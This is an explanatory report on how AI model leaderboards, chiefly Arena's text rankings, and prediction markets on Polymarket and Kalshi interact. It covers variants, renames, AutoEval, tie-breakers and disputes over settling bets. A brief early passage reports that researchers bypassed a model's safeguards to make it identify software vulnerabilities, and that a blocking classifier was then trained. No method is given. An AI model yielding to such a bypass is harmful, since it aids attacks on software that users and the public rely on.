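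Other testers separated the two models' work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered alone, and at or near the top when Opus 4.8 filled in for it. The ranking on Fable 5's own answers is a better measure of the model, while the ranking that includes Opus 4.8's answers is a better measure of what a customer gets.

The safeguards began to change almost immediately. One limited help with developing advanced language models, and users couldn't see when it applied. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 June that Anthropic had apologized and decided to make that safeguard visible.

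The suspension led to a larger change. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. The classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Opus 4.8 answers those instead.

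### Which votes Arena kept

Arena's 12 July restriction applied to the code, vision, document and search leaderboards. The changelog doesn't list the text leaderboard, which suggests that Arena kept the June votes there.

The vote counts fit that explanation but don't prove it. IT之家 listed Fable 5 with 7,252 text votes on 12 July and 17,799 on 2 August, an increase of about 500 a day. At that rate, Fable 5 would have gained about 5,500 votes in the eleven days between its return and 12 July, and the other 1,700 or so would date from June. But it gained only about 270 votes a day over the five weeks after 2 August. If the rate was already falling in July, all 7,252 votes could have come after the return.

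Keeping the June votes probably made little difference to the text score. In November, Fable 5 was about 22 points ahead of Opus 4.8. If the new classifier sent an extra 10% of prompts to Opus 4.8, Fable 5's score would fall by roughly two points. The classifier would have to send more than a quarter of all prompts to Opus 4.8 to erase the six-point lead Fable 5 had in June.

The web development score changed much more. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded 1665 points for Fable 5 on 11 June, but on 2 August, with the June votes gone, it had 1630. Opus 4.8 had 1566, so the classifier would have had to redirect about a third of requests to explain the whole drop, which seems too many. The June score came from only a few days of voting, so some of it was probably luck.

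Voting can't quickly show whether a change like this matters. By 22 November, IT之家 listed Fable 5 with 45,315 text votes and a confidence interval of plus or minus four points. Two versions would each need about that many votes before a six-point difference between them could be distinguished from chance. Fable 5 had three days of public voting before the suspension.

Benchmark scores can have the same problem. In August, Fable 5 led the coding average on LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly rewritten questions, with 85.99 to 83.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that some experts thought Fable 5's score already reflected the new classifier. If they were wrong, retesting Fable 5 with the classifier could reduce its lead of only two points.

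### First place on 30 June

Kalshi's market on the best AI model at the end of June paid out on claude-opus-4-6-thinking, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that reasons before it answers. Doroshenko ranked it second on 11 June, with 1504 points to Fable 5's 1510. The suspension probably did not disqualify Fable 5.

The evidence that Fable 5 was still listed is indirect. Arena's changelog records no removal in June, and Arena added it to the search leaderboard on 15 June, which shows that Arena was willing to publish a score for a suspended model. Model Intelligence Tracker's *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) still listed Fable 5 first at 1510 on 20 June, but the report is automated and could have copied an old figure.

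Style control could explain the payout more simply. A later market on whether claude-fable-5 would be the best model on 25 July used Arena's text table without style control, and Orrery, a site that tracks such markets, shows its price at zero. Fable 5 was available again by then, and it led the default table on 12 July and 2 August. It therefore seems to have trailed another model on unadjusted votes, as it probably did on 30 June.

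Traders who bet on companies rather than models faced less risk. In mid-June, Struct showed a 90% price on Anthropic having the best model at the end of the month, but only 59% on Fable 5 returning for US customers by 22 June. Anthropic also made the second-place model, so it could still come first without its top model.

### Variants, names and missing entries

Fable 5 changed while its name stayed the same. Arena's lists include several other changes that make it unclear what counts as one model.

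Variants of the same model most commonly differ in reasoning effort. On 2 August, Arena listed Claude Opus 5 twice, at "high" and "max" effort. The two were almost level on the text leaderboard, at 1492 and 1490, but max effort was 36 points ahead in web development. Listing variants separately shows readers this difference, but it also adds near-duplicates to the table. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 each appeared twice in the text top ten that day. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max was fifth. It would have been fourth if each model were counted only once, and Alibaba would have been second if each company were counted only once.

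A model can also be ranked with a tool attached. In July Arena added GPT-5.6 Sol to its web development leaderboard with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and marked the entry "codex-harness". It scored 1620 on 2 August. Arena added the model without Codex to its code rankings on 31 July, but that version wasn't in the web development top ten, where the lowest score was 1561. If both versions were in the same table by 2 August, Codex raised the model's score by at least 59 points.

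Where a model runs can also matter, and Arena has handled this in two ways. In September 2025 it listed versions of the image model Seedream 4 separately because different companies hosted them, which kept unlike results apart. In August 2026 it switched two Cosmos3 image models from an outside host to their own endpoints (the connections through which Arena's software reaches them) and updated the scores under the existing names, so readers see a single current score for each model.

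Companies often enter a preview of a model before releasing the finished version. On 24 June Arena retired qwen3.7-plus-preview from its vision leaderboard and added qwen3.7-plus. A forecaster who had bet on the preview would need to know whether the finished model counted as the same one.

Renaming a model can make a forecasting question hard to resolve if the question identifies the model by its label. On 2 August, claude-opus-4-6-thinking had 1505 points and 67,203 votes. Five weeks later, IT之家 didn't list that name, but it did list claude-opus-4-6-high, with the same score and 72,099 votes. A new entry could hardly have collected that many votes in five weeks, so Arena must have renamed the old one, though its changelog doesn't mention this. Arena also relabelled Fable 5 as claude-fable-5-high.

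Leaderboards sometimes give an old name to a different model. In March 2026 Arena added a date to the name of an older version of the image model grok-imagine-image and gave the undated name to the latest version. Anyone who then resolved a question from February by searching for "grok-imagine-image" would have found the wrong model's score.

Renaming can also make an old model look new. IT之家 reported in July that kimi-k3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had entered the text top ten. Two weeks later, IT之家 described kimi-k3-max as a new entry in 13th place. Arena had just added "Max" to the model's name on the agent leaderboard to show its reasoning effort, so the two may have been the same model.

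Finally, an entry can disappear from one leaderboard and stay on another. Arena retired Meta's Muse Spark from its code leaderboard on 18 June, but the model was still tenth on the text leaderboard in August. Claude Opus 4.8 was 27th on the text leaderboard in IT之家's table for 15 November and was no longer listed a week later. A question about its rank at the end of the month would have needed a rule for missing models.

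### AutoEval and close races

On 30 July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional score before enough people have voted on it. AutoEval relies on a reward model, an AI model that Arena trained on millions of past votes to predict which answers people prefer. Arena describes four steps:

1. Arena's software samples real prompts, with the answers they received, from live battles.
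2. The new model answers the same prompts, and its answers replace one side of each battle.
3. The reward model gives each answer a number and turns the difference into a probability.
4. The software combines these automatic votes with people's votes on other models and calculates an Arena score in the usual way.

The third step uses the version of the Bradley-Terry formula with powers of e, but replaces the models' strengths with the reward scores of their answers. If the new model's answer scores 2.4 and its opponent's scores 2.0, the new model's probability of winning is about 60%. It therefore receives 0.6 of a vote, whereas a human voter who preferred its answer would have given it a full vote.

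The whole process takes less than an hour. To test it, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the one from human votes. In comparisons between pairs of models, accuracy depended on how far apart they were:

| True gap between two models | How often AutoEval chose the better one |
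|---|---|
| More than 15 points | 100% |
| More than 10 points | Over 90% |
| 5 points or less | No figure, because live votes can't separate the models either |

First place usually depends on gaps smaller than those AutoEval handles well. Fable 5 led the text leaderboard by one point on 12 July, four on 2 August and two on 6 September. Gemini 4 Carbon led by seven on 22 November. The high correlation doesn't help much with gaps this small, because a method can rank 40 models almost perfectly and still put the top two in the wrong order.

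Collecting more automatic votes wouldn't solve this. Chance errors shrink as votes accumulate, but a bias in the reward model shifts votes in the same direction however many there are. If the reward model slightly overrates a new model's style and gives it 51.5% of the votes against an equally good model, the new model gains about ten points, whether Arena collects a thousand votes or a million. A new leader may well have a style that few past votes cover. Arena acknowledges that people's preferences keep changing and that differences between good models have become subtler.

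AutoEval is therefore better for making a shortlist than for naming a winner, and Arena recommends it for shortlisting. Some betting contracts exclude its scores. AutoEval could also help with cases like Fable 5. Arena could give a model the same prompts before and after a change in its safeguards and compare the answers directly, without waiting months for votes. It would have to collect the first set of answers before the company replaced the old version.

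### Can an unavailable model be the best?

Suspending Fable 5 didn't make its answers any worse. If "best" refers to ability, the model that led on 11 June could keep its place on 13 June, even though it was suspended.

But a ranking by ability alone would also have to consider models that are never released to the public. Mythos 5 was the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, so it would have a strong claim to first place, but most people couldn't check whether it deserved it. A suspended leader is also no help to someone choosing a model to use that week. In June, Arena compromised by letting a suspended model keep its score but not collect new votes.

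Availability is also a matter of degree. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred access by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't immediately check users' nationality. If it could have, the best available model would have depended on the user's nationality.

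On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. They had it back by 30 June, when ordinary customers still had to wait a day for Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same division in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 generally but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners.

A leaderboard can omit a publicly available model for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic required that customer data for Fable 5 be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, refused to let its private questions be retained, so it didn't run its verified evaluation on Fable 5.

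A forecasting question can avoid most of this by requiring that members of the public in a named country can use the model at the check time. The word "use" matters because on 30 June 2026 Anthropic was legally free to offer Fable 5, but its customers couldn't use it until the next day.

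## How Polymarket and Kalshi settled the same leaderboard differently

At the end of October 2026, Polymarket paid traders who had bet on Google having the best AI model, while Kalshi settled all three of its contracts on that day's top model as "No". Both operators followed their own rules and used Arena's text leaderboard with style control removed. The outcomes differed because Polymarket's traders had bet on companies, while Kalshi's had bet on three named models, and a different model came first.

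### The rules for 31 December 2026

Polymarket and Kalshi both use that leaderboard again for their December markets. The rules below come from DeFi Rate and from *TOPMODEL*, Kalshi's terms for contracts on named models.

| Rule | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of each contract | A company | A named AI model |
| Leaderboard | Arena text, style control removed | The same |
| Check time in New York | Noon | 10 a.m. |
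| Deciding column | Rank | Rank (UB) |
| If models tie | Higher Arena score, including decimals that the table doesn't show, then alphabetical order of companies | Higher Arena score, then more votes, then earlier release |
| AutoEval scores | Excluded | No rule |
| If Arena is down at the check time | Wait for the first check after it returns | Kalshi decides the payouts under its rulebook |
| If Arena never returns | "Other" wins | Kalshi decides, as above |

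A new model could take the lead at 11 a.m. and win on Polymarket but not on Kalshi, though the risk is small. From August 2025 to October 2026, month-end checks showed at least six lead changes. If those changes fell at random over the 426 days, about one in 850 two-hour windows would contain one. The real rate is somewhat higher if the lead also changed and changed back within a month.

Kalshi's binding terms don't mention style control, even though that setting decided the August 2025 market. The instruction is instead in a note on the market's page. For example, users of the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare can trade a Kalshi contract on a page titled *Best AI at the end of 2026?*, which has a note to select "Remove Style Control" when checking the leaderboard. Kalshi's terms give Gemini-Exp-1206, a Google model from December 2024, as an example of a model name, so Kalshi probably drafted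 the terms when the table without style control was still the default and nobody needed to specify it.

Kalshi has contracts on which company leads on 31 December, like the one on Solflare's page, and separate contracts on which model leads. If a Gemini model that Kalshi hasn't listed comes first, the contract on Google should pay a dollar, while every contract on a named model pays nothing.

Kalshi's terms still call the source "LMSYS", after the research group that started the site, and give its old web address. This is harmless because the address is included only "for convenience" and isn't binding. If Arena renames a model, the contract still applies to that model under its new name. This rule would have protected anyone holding a contract on claude-opus-4-6-thinking when Arena relabelled it in late summer 2026.

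Kalshi bars Arena's employees and anyone with material nonpublic information from trading these contracts. The rule excludes some of the people best able to predict the result. A company that tests a model privately on Arena sees its score before the public does, so an employee who knows that score and the launch date isn't allowed to trade.

### Fifteen months of results

DeFi Rate has compiled the results of both venues' monthly markets. The volumes are only roughly comparable, because Kalshi's figure is the combined face value of its contracts and Polymarket's is the total it reports for the market.

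| Month | Polymarket paid on | Volume | Kalshi paid on | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google | $7.5m | gemini-2.5-pro | $0.29m |
| September 2025 | Google | $2.9m | gemini-2.5-pro | $0.09m |
| October 2025 | Google | $4.7m | gemini-2.5-pro | $0.28m |
| November 2025 | Google | $7.5m | gemini-3-pro | $0.81m |
| December 2025 | Google | $36.3m | gemini-3-pro | $0.47m |
| January 2026 | Google | $29.0m | gemini-3-pro | $1.54m |
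| February 2026 | Anthropic | $22.5m | claude-opus-4-6 | $3.23m |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | $16.2m | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $0.56m |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | $21.1m | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $1.41m |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $11.9m | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $0.90m |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | $22.3m | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $0.06m |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | $8.2m | None of those listed | $1.69m |
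| August 2026 | Anthropic | $3.3m | claude-opus-5-max | $0.16m |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | $4.2m | None of those listed | $0.25m |
| October 2026 | Google | $4.2m | None of those listed | $0.10m |

In twelve of the fifteen months, Kalshi's winning model belonged to the company that Polymarket paid on. In the other three, Kalshi had no contract on the leader, so it had no winning model. The venues never paid on rival companies, so neither the two-hour gap nor the different tie-breakers has visibly mattered so far.

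A milder form of the same problem arose between February and March 2026, when the lead passed from claude-opus-4-6 to the version of it that reasons before answering. Polymarket's Anthropic contract covered both versions, but a Kalshi trader who expected Opus 4.6 to stay ahead could lose by choosing the wrong version.

Arena's changelog makes it possible to work out which models probably led in the three months without a Kalshi winner.

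| Check | Probable leader | Added to the text leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 27 July |
| 30 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 September |
| 31 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | By 28 October |

There is strong evidence that Opus 5 led the leaderboard in July. Polymarket paid on Anthropic, and claude-opus-4-6-thinking had lost the lead. Kalshi would surely have listed that model after its four wins in a row. Arena added Opus 5 at two effort settings four days before the check. The "max" setting won in August, but the "high" setting could have been ahead on 31 July.

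September is less certain. Claude Fable 5.1 joined the leaderboard on 2 September and could also have led at the end of the month. Kalshi would have had four weeks to add a contract on it, whereas Opus 5.5 arrived only five days before the check.

A Google model led in October, almost certainly Carbon or Gemini 4 Argon. Argon had been on the leaderboard since 30 September. Arena hadn't announced Carbon by 26 October, but Carbon was in the table two days later. Carbon was probably the October winner, because in November it led Argon by 11 points without style control. So in each of the three months, the probable winner joined the leaderboard in the last week of the month.

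Because every contract was settled "No" rather than cancelled, traders who had bought "No" collected a dollar on each contract. Suppose three listed models have "Yes" prices of 60, 20 and 10 cents. Buying "No" on all three costs 40 + 80 + 90 cents, or $2.10. If one of the three models wins, the "No" contracts on the other two pay $2.00 in total and the trader loses ten cents. If an unlisted model wins, all three pay and the trader gains 90 cents. The bet breaks even on average when the chance of an unlisted winner is 10%, which matches the ten cents by which the three "Yes" prices fall short of a dollar.

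The prices of the listed Claude models don't add up to Anthropic's chance of leading, because the total leaves out any Claude model without a contract, such as one Anthropic hasn't released yet.

Contracts on companies can have the same gap. Kalshi also has a market on which company will lead LiveBench's coding average on 31 December 2026. As 商傳媒 reported in August, all nine contracts pay nothing if a company without a contract leads. A panel of eight forecasters gave that outcome a 9.5% chance. Kalshi had no contract on the start-up Abacus.AI, which was then fifth with 82.47 points, three and a half behind the leader.

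### How Polymarket's wording followed Arena's changes

Polymarket has rewritten its rules several times since August 2025. The table shows four of its markets on Arena's text leaderboard.

| Check | Measure | Tie-breakers |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | Highest Arena score | Alphabetical order of companies |
| 17 April 2026 | Highest Arena score | Alphabetical order of models |
| 8 May 2026 | Highest rank | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order of models |
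| 31 October 2026 (third place) | Lab rank, ignoring AutoEval scores | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order of companies |

All four specify that style control is off, which rules had to do once Arena published two versions of the table. For December 2025, Polymarket also ran a market on the default table, which has style control on. That market is reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December? (Style Control On)*. It drew $2.4 million, about a fifteenth of the volume on the table with style control off, and both markets resolved to Google.

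Polymarket switched from score to rank more than five months after Arena changed its ranking method. Until November 2025, several models could share first place in Arena's rank column, so a rule based on rank alone often couldn't pick one winner, though the score usually could. On 14 November 2025, Arena introduced a method that gives every model its own place (LMArena, 2026). Rank then became the better measure because it accounts for decimals that the displayed score omits. Polymarket still used the score in Accrue's *Top AI model on April 24? (Style Control On)*, but had switched to rank by the 8 May market, reproduced in Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8? (Style Control Off)*.

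Polymarket then had markets under both the old and new rules. The end-of-June market, as copied in Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model*, still depended on the highest score, presumably because it had opened before the change.

The two rules nearly always produce the same leader because Arena sorts its table by score. They can differ when the top two models show the same whole-number score. If the gap between them is equally likely to be anything up to ten points in either direction, this happens about 5% of the time. The score-based rules broke ties alphabetically but didn't specify whether hidden decimals counted, so a Google model at 1540.3 could have lost to an Anthropic model at 1539.8. The newer wording prevents that outcome.

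The rules took longer to reflect Arena's new web address than its new scoring tool. The 8 May rules still gave the address that Arena had dropped in January. Polymarket's *Third-best AI Lab end of October?*, which opened on 12 August, links directly to the table without style control, so whoever checks the result no longer has to find the right setting. Its rules also exclude AutoEval scores, which Arena had introduced only 13 days before the market opened.

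Ranking each lab only once also prevented one company from taking first, second and third place. In February 2026, under the rules in Accrue's *Will Company E have the third-best AI model*, the company that owned the model with the third-highest score won. On 24 November, Google's Carbon, Argon and Neon held the first three places without style control, so under those rules Google would have been the best, second-best and third-best company at once.

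Polymarket doesn't update every open market when it improves its wording. Its *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* market has the same noon check on 31 December as the monthly market, but only the monthly market's rules exclude AutoEval scores. If a new model led that day with a provisional AutoEval score, it wouldn't count in the monthly market, but the year-end market might pay on it, provided Arena gave it a rank.

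### What "Rank (UB)" means now

Kalshi settled by the leaderboard's Rank (UB) column, which no longer appears under that name. "UB" stood for upper bound, and Arena now publishes this value as the best rank in the rank spread. The column now called Rank contains the raw rank.

Someone settling a Kalshi contract could therefore use either the best rank, which matches the old definition, or the raw rank, which has the most similar label. Under the current terms, both nearly always give the same winner. The model with the highest score always has a best rank of 1, because no other model's interval can lie entirely above one that contains the highest score. Several models may share that rank, but Kalshi then breaks the tie by Arena score, which picks the same leader as the raw rank.

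The choice of column matters much more for contracts without that tie-breaker. Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025* lists a contract on older terms, to which an April 2025 amendment didn't apply. Under those terms, a tie in Rank (UB) settles every outcome "No". Gemini cost 88 cents, ChatGPT nine and Grok five, for a total of $1.02. The prices buyers pay often add up to slightly more than a dollar, but the total would have been lower if traders had thought such a tie likely. They seem to have expected Kalshi to use a column without ties.

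Kalshi's *TOPAI* sets out another such contract, on whether a company will have the top-ranked model on any day before a given date. Kalshi checks the leaderboard every morning, and tied models don't count. On Arena's default table for 22 November 2026, Carbon, two other Google models and one Meta model all had a best rank of 1. Google would therefore have had no sole leader that day by best rank, but it would have had one by raw rank.

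Kalshi has offered such a contract for 2026, and Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* lists OpenAI at 51 cents and Meta at 28. A buyer needed to know which leaderboard column Kalshi would use to settle it. A new OpenAI model would need a lead of only a tenth of a point under raw rank, but under best rank its lead would have to clear every other model's interval, which could take 15 or 20 points.

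### One tie, two winners

Suppose that two models are tied when both venues check the leaderboard on 31 December, and that Arena shows both in first place.

| | Anthropic's model | Google's model |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 1 |
| Arena score, to the last decimal | 1540 | 1540 |
| Votes | 6,000 | 27,000 |

The models tie on rank and score under both markets' rules. Polymarket then goes by alphabetical order, so Anthropic wins, while Kalshi goes by the number of votes, so Google's model wins.

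A trader could lose on both venues. If she buys Google on Polymarket for 45 cents and Anthropic's model on Kalshi for 50, sure that one of the two models will lead, she expects exactly one contract to pay a dollar, guaranteeing her a five-cent profit. With this tie, neither contract pays, and she loses all 95 cents. DeFi Rate warns readers to compare the models covered, the deadlines and the tie-breakers before trying such a trade.

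An exact tie is very unlikely, and Arena's current method gives every model a separate rank. A tie in the rounded scores that Arena displays is more plausible. If Anthropic's model had 1540.3 points and Google's had 1539.8, the table would show 1540 for both. Polymarket would pay on Anthropic, but Kalshi's terms don't specify whether the decimals count. If Kalshi used best rank and the displayed score, Google's model would still win on votes.

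The three Claude models that shared a displayed score of 1503 on 22 November 2026 were tied in this way. If they had topped the table, each would have won under a different rule.

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Raw rank, using the hidden decimals | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Displayed score, then votes | Claude Opus 4.6, with 84,188 votes |
| Displayed score, then alphabetical order | Claude Fable 5.1 |

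Only the hidden decimals reflect how the models compare, and the differences they show are far smaller than the margin of error. Counting votes favours models that have been on the leaderboard for longer. Alphabetical order always favours Anthropic over Google and Google over OpenAI, and the winner of a tie can change when a company changes its name. xAI would once have lost a tie to Tencent, but it would win under its newer name, SpaceXAI. Both rules are arbitrary, but they work as tie-breakers because traders know them in advance.

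### Outages, missing data and late corrections

If Arena's site is down at noon on 31 December, Polymarket will wait for it to return. If the site comes back at 6 p.m. with a new model in first place, that model's company wins, even though the model wasn't on the leaderboard at noon.

If the leaderboard closed permanently, Polymarket's own contracts would resolve differently from one another. The monthly market would resolve to "Other", so everyone who had bet on a named company would lose. The year-end company market would use another source, which its rules don't name. *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* would resolve "No". Someone who was right about Google leading could therefore lose a bet in the monthly market and win the same bet in the year-end one.

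Under Kalshi's terms, the company decides the payouts if there is an outage. If it handled a failed check as it handled Cardi B's appearance at the Super Bowl, it would pay each side its last traded price. A contract on Carbon that had last traded at 80 cents would pay 80 cents to "Yes" and 20 cents to "No". That is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows who led, but a trader who had bought "Yes" at 90 cents would lose money without having been wrong.

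Arena's downloadable data can also differ from its website. In *Text style control is out of sync* (andreferretti), a user reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash was in the website's top ten but missing from the dataset. An Arena employee added the model by hand and promised to look into why the automatic update had failed. Anyone who settles a question from the dataset would miss such a model, even if it were in first place. The dataset is still useful for checking old results if someone compares it with a saved copy of the page.

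Mistakes on the website itself are harder to deal with. Under Kalshi's terms, changes to the leaderboard after the check time don't count, and Kalshi must normally settle by the next day, though it can begin a review before then. If Arena discovered a week later that false votes had put a model in first place, the payout would stand. Waiting longer would catch more errors, but it would also delay payouts, and a correction made after two weeks could be hard to separate from the effect of two weeks of new votes.

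### Who decides a dispute

The best-documented disputes on these venues have been about the meaning of a single word. Kalshi and Polymarket disagreed over whether Cardi B had "performed", and in late 2025 Polymarket's traders argued over whether its own American exchange was "live". Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that the company had quietly opened the exchange to a small group of testers in November. Traders had bet more than $59 million on whether it would launch by the end of the year. Some thought a limited opening counted and others didn't, so the question went to a vote on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger.

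A vote takes the decision away from the company, which in this case also controlled the event. But the voters hold cryptocurrency tokens, and some of them may also have bet on the question. Kalshi's approach is quicker and leaves one company accountable, but that company interprets rules it wrote itself. According to Steptoe, after the Cardi B complaint the American regulator emphasized that prediction markets run on their own rulebooks, which the regulator doesn't draft. Steptoe therefore advises operators to limit their own discretion, since broad powers invite challenges when large sums are at stake.

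Other forecasting sites rely more openly on human judgement. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, the person who asked a question normally resolves it, and can cancel it and return the stakes. Metaculus scores people's probability forecasts instead of taking bets. Its staff resolve the questions and can annul one so that no forecasts on it count.

This flexibility helps when the source changes. Suppose a question written in October 2025 asked how many models would be ranked first on Arena on 31 December. Models could share first place then, so the answer might have been three. After Arena's change in November, the rank column could show only one model in first place. A strict reading would resolve the question as "one", although the forecasters were trying to predict how close the race would be. A person resolving the question could instead count the models with a best rank of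 1, or annul the question if that seemed too large a change.

Forecasters must also predict how the judge will resolve the question. If one judge would count the best ranks and another would annul the question, two equally good forecasters could reasonably give different answers. Clarifying the question early reduces this problem, but it can also change the value of bets that people have already made. That is an annoyance on a site with play money, but in Polymarket's December 2025 market, which had $36 million in volume, it could have cost somebody a lot of money.

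### Precise rules and the question people meant

For a large market, "Which company's model has the highest raw rank on one table at noon?" is a better question than "Which company has the best AI model?", even though most people who ask the second probably don't mean the first. Traders can check the ranking themselves, and neither the operator nor a group of voters has to decide what "best" means. The contract's title should be as narrow as its rules, because many people will read only the title.

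Kalshi's precision doesn't justify its results for July, September and October 2026. The title of its November market is a question about what the top AI model will be, and Arena's table always has a top model. But a trader who correctly expected a brand-new model to lead couldn't buy a contract for it, and could only bet against all the others.

Polymarket had already dealt with this in its own markets on named models. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17? (Style Control Off)* shows thirteen spare places for models that might arrive later, two of which Polymarket filled with Meta's Muse Spark and the Chinese model GLM-5.1. The market also had a contract on any other model. In the 8 May market, Polymarket no longer added models after opening and put every unlisted one under "Other".

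An "Other" contract would have paid out on Kalshi in all three months, and settling it requires no judgement. It is less informative than a contract on a named model, because its price can't show which newcomer is expected to win. Spare places avoid this problem only if the operator fills them quickly, and in July, September and October it would probably have had less than a week to do so.

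## How Google took the lead in October 2026 when traders gave it 8%

*Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026) reports that on 27 September 2026, a Polymarket contract cost 8 cents and would pay a dollar if Google had the best AI model at the end of October. Three days later, Arena added Google's Gemini 4 Argon to its text leaderboard. The contract paid out on 31 October.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
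| 25 September | Arena adds Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to the text leaderboard |
| 27 September | Google's October contract costs 8 cents |
| 30 September | Arena adds Gemini 4 Argon |
| 13 October | Google's price is 70% |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon is on the leaderboard |
| 31 October | Polymarket pays out on Google |

商傳媒 reported the other prices on 13 October. Anthropic had 23%, OpenAI had less than 1%, and Meta had risen from about 1.5% to 3.5% after releasing Muse Wonder.

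### What traders could have known

In late September, the case for Anthropic looked strong. It had led at every month-end from February to August, and Opus 5.5 had just taken first place in the default table with 1509 points (杨, 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*).

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its smaller Flash class. In August, 商傳媒 had reported that Google had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because it was having trouble meeting the company's performance targets. A large Google model was overdue, so one might well arrive in October, but the delays also suggested to traders that it might disappoint.

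Few outsiders would have guessed how good Argon was. It scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, 23 points above Google's previous large model. Traders had bet on a similar question in July, when Orrery's *Will the next Google Gemini Pro model added to the Arena Leaderboard* showed a 33% price on a first score of at least 1490. That price had fallen by 31 percentage points in a day, and only about $700 was available to trade against, so one person could have moved it. Argon's first score in the default table was 1525. (It doesn't have "Pro" in its name, so it may not have counted for that contract.)

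### Splitting the forecast into four parts

A company that is behind usually needs a new model to take the lead. The model has to come out in time, get onto the leaderboard before the check, start with the highest score, and still have the highest score when the market closes:

P(Google leads) = P(release) × P(listing) × P(first at debut) × P(still first at the check)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Here is the calculation with invented numbers for 27 September:

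| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Google releases a large model in time | 35% | 35% |
| Arena lists it before the check | 90% | 31.5% |
| It debuts in first place | 35% | 11.0% |
| Google is still first on 31 October | 75% | 8.3% |

None of these guesses is outlandish, and together they give almost exactly the market price. But the result is sensitive to them. Someone who gave the release a 60% chance and a first-place debut a 50% chance would get 20%, and would have thought the contract very cheap at 8 cents.

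Argon's arrival settled the first three steps at once. Only the last step remained, and its 75% probability is close to the 70% that traders were paying on 13 October. So the price could rise almost ninefold without anyone changing their mind about the last step.

### Delays in listing a model

The listing step is easy to forget because many models appear on the text leaderboard within a day or two of their release, but some take much longer. Arena's changelog shows the delay between several models' first listing on a coding leaderboard and their listing on the text one.

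| AI model | First coding listing | Text listing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 July, with Codex | 31 July | 21 days |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 September | 25 September | 15 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 September | 11 September | 6 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 September | 25 September | 2 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 30 September | None |

A model released in mid-October with a three-week delay would have missed the October check. Google's record was better than the 90% in the example, since Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash had also joined both leaderboards on the same day.

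Argon's listing made Google the favourite before most people could try the model. According to Artificial Analysis, Google was still rolling it out to selected users.

### First scores and later drift

The last step can fail because the new model's score falls or because a rival releases something better. First scores do tend to fall. These scores are from the default table, mostly as reported by 杨, whose November figures can differ by a point from IT之家's:

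| AI model | First score | Score on 22 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1518 | 1512 | −6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1525 | 1520 | −5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1509 | 1506 | −3 |
| Muse Wonder | 1513 | 1512 | −1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1528 | 1528 | 0 |

Four of the five scores fell and Carbon's stayed the same, for an average drop of three points. The winner's curse probably explains some of the drop. Subtracting three points from a new leader's score is a reasonable correction, though five models are too few to estimate the number precisely.

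Drift was not much of a threat to Argon's lead over Opus 5.5, which was 16 points at the start and still 14 in late November. Those figures are from style-controlled scores. The market used the table without style control, where the lead may have been somewhat different.

A new Anthropic model was the bigger danger. Between 6 June and 25 September, Arena added five models from Anthropic's Opus and Fable lines to the text leaderboard, an average of one every 28 days. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the 18 days after 13 October is:

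1 − e^(−18/28) ≈ 47%

If half of them would beat Argon, Anthropic's chance was about 24%, close to the traders' 23%. The match is partly luck, since "half" is a guess, but it shows that a 70% price on Google was sensible even with a comfortable lead. In October, Anthropic added only the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to the text leaderboard, and Google added Carbon.

### Predicting that last month's leader will win again

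A forecast is useful only if it beats a simple rule. The obvious rule here is that the company that led at the end of last month will still lead at the end of this one.

DeFi Rate's results run from August 2025 to October 2026, which gives 14 pairs of consecutive months. The leading company changed twice, in February and October 2026, so the rule was right 12 times out of 14, or 86%.

Predicting that last month's leader will stay ahead works much less well for individual models than for companies. The leading model changed six or seven times, depending on which setting of Claude Opus 5 was ahead in July, so "same model as last month" was right only seven or eight times. Companies often replace their own leading model, which is why a bet on a company is much safer than a bet on a model.

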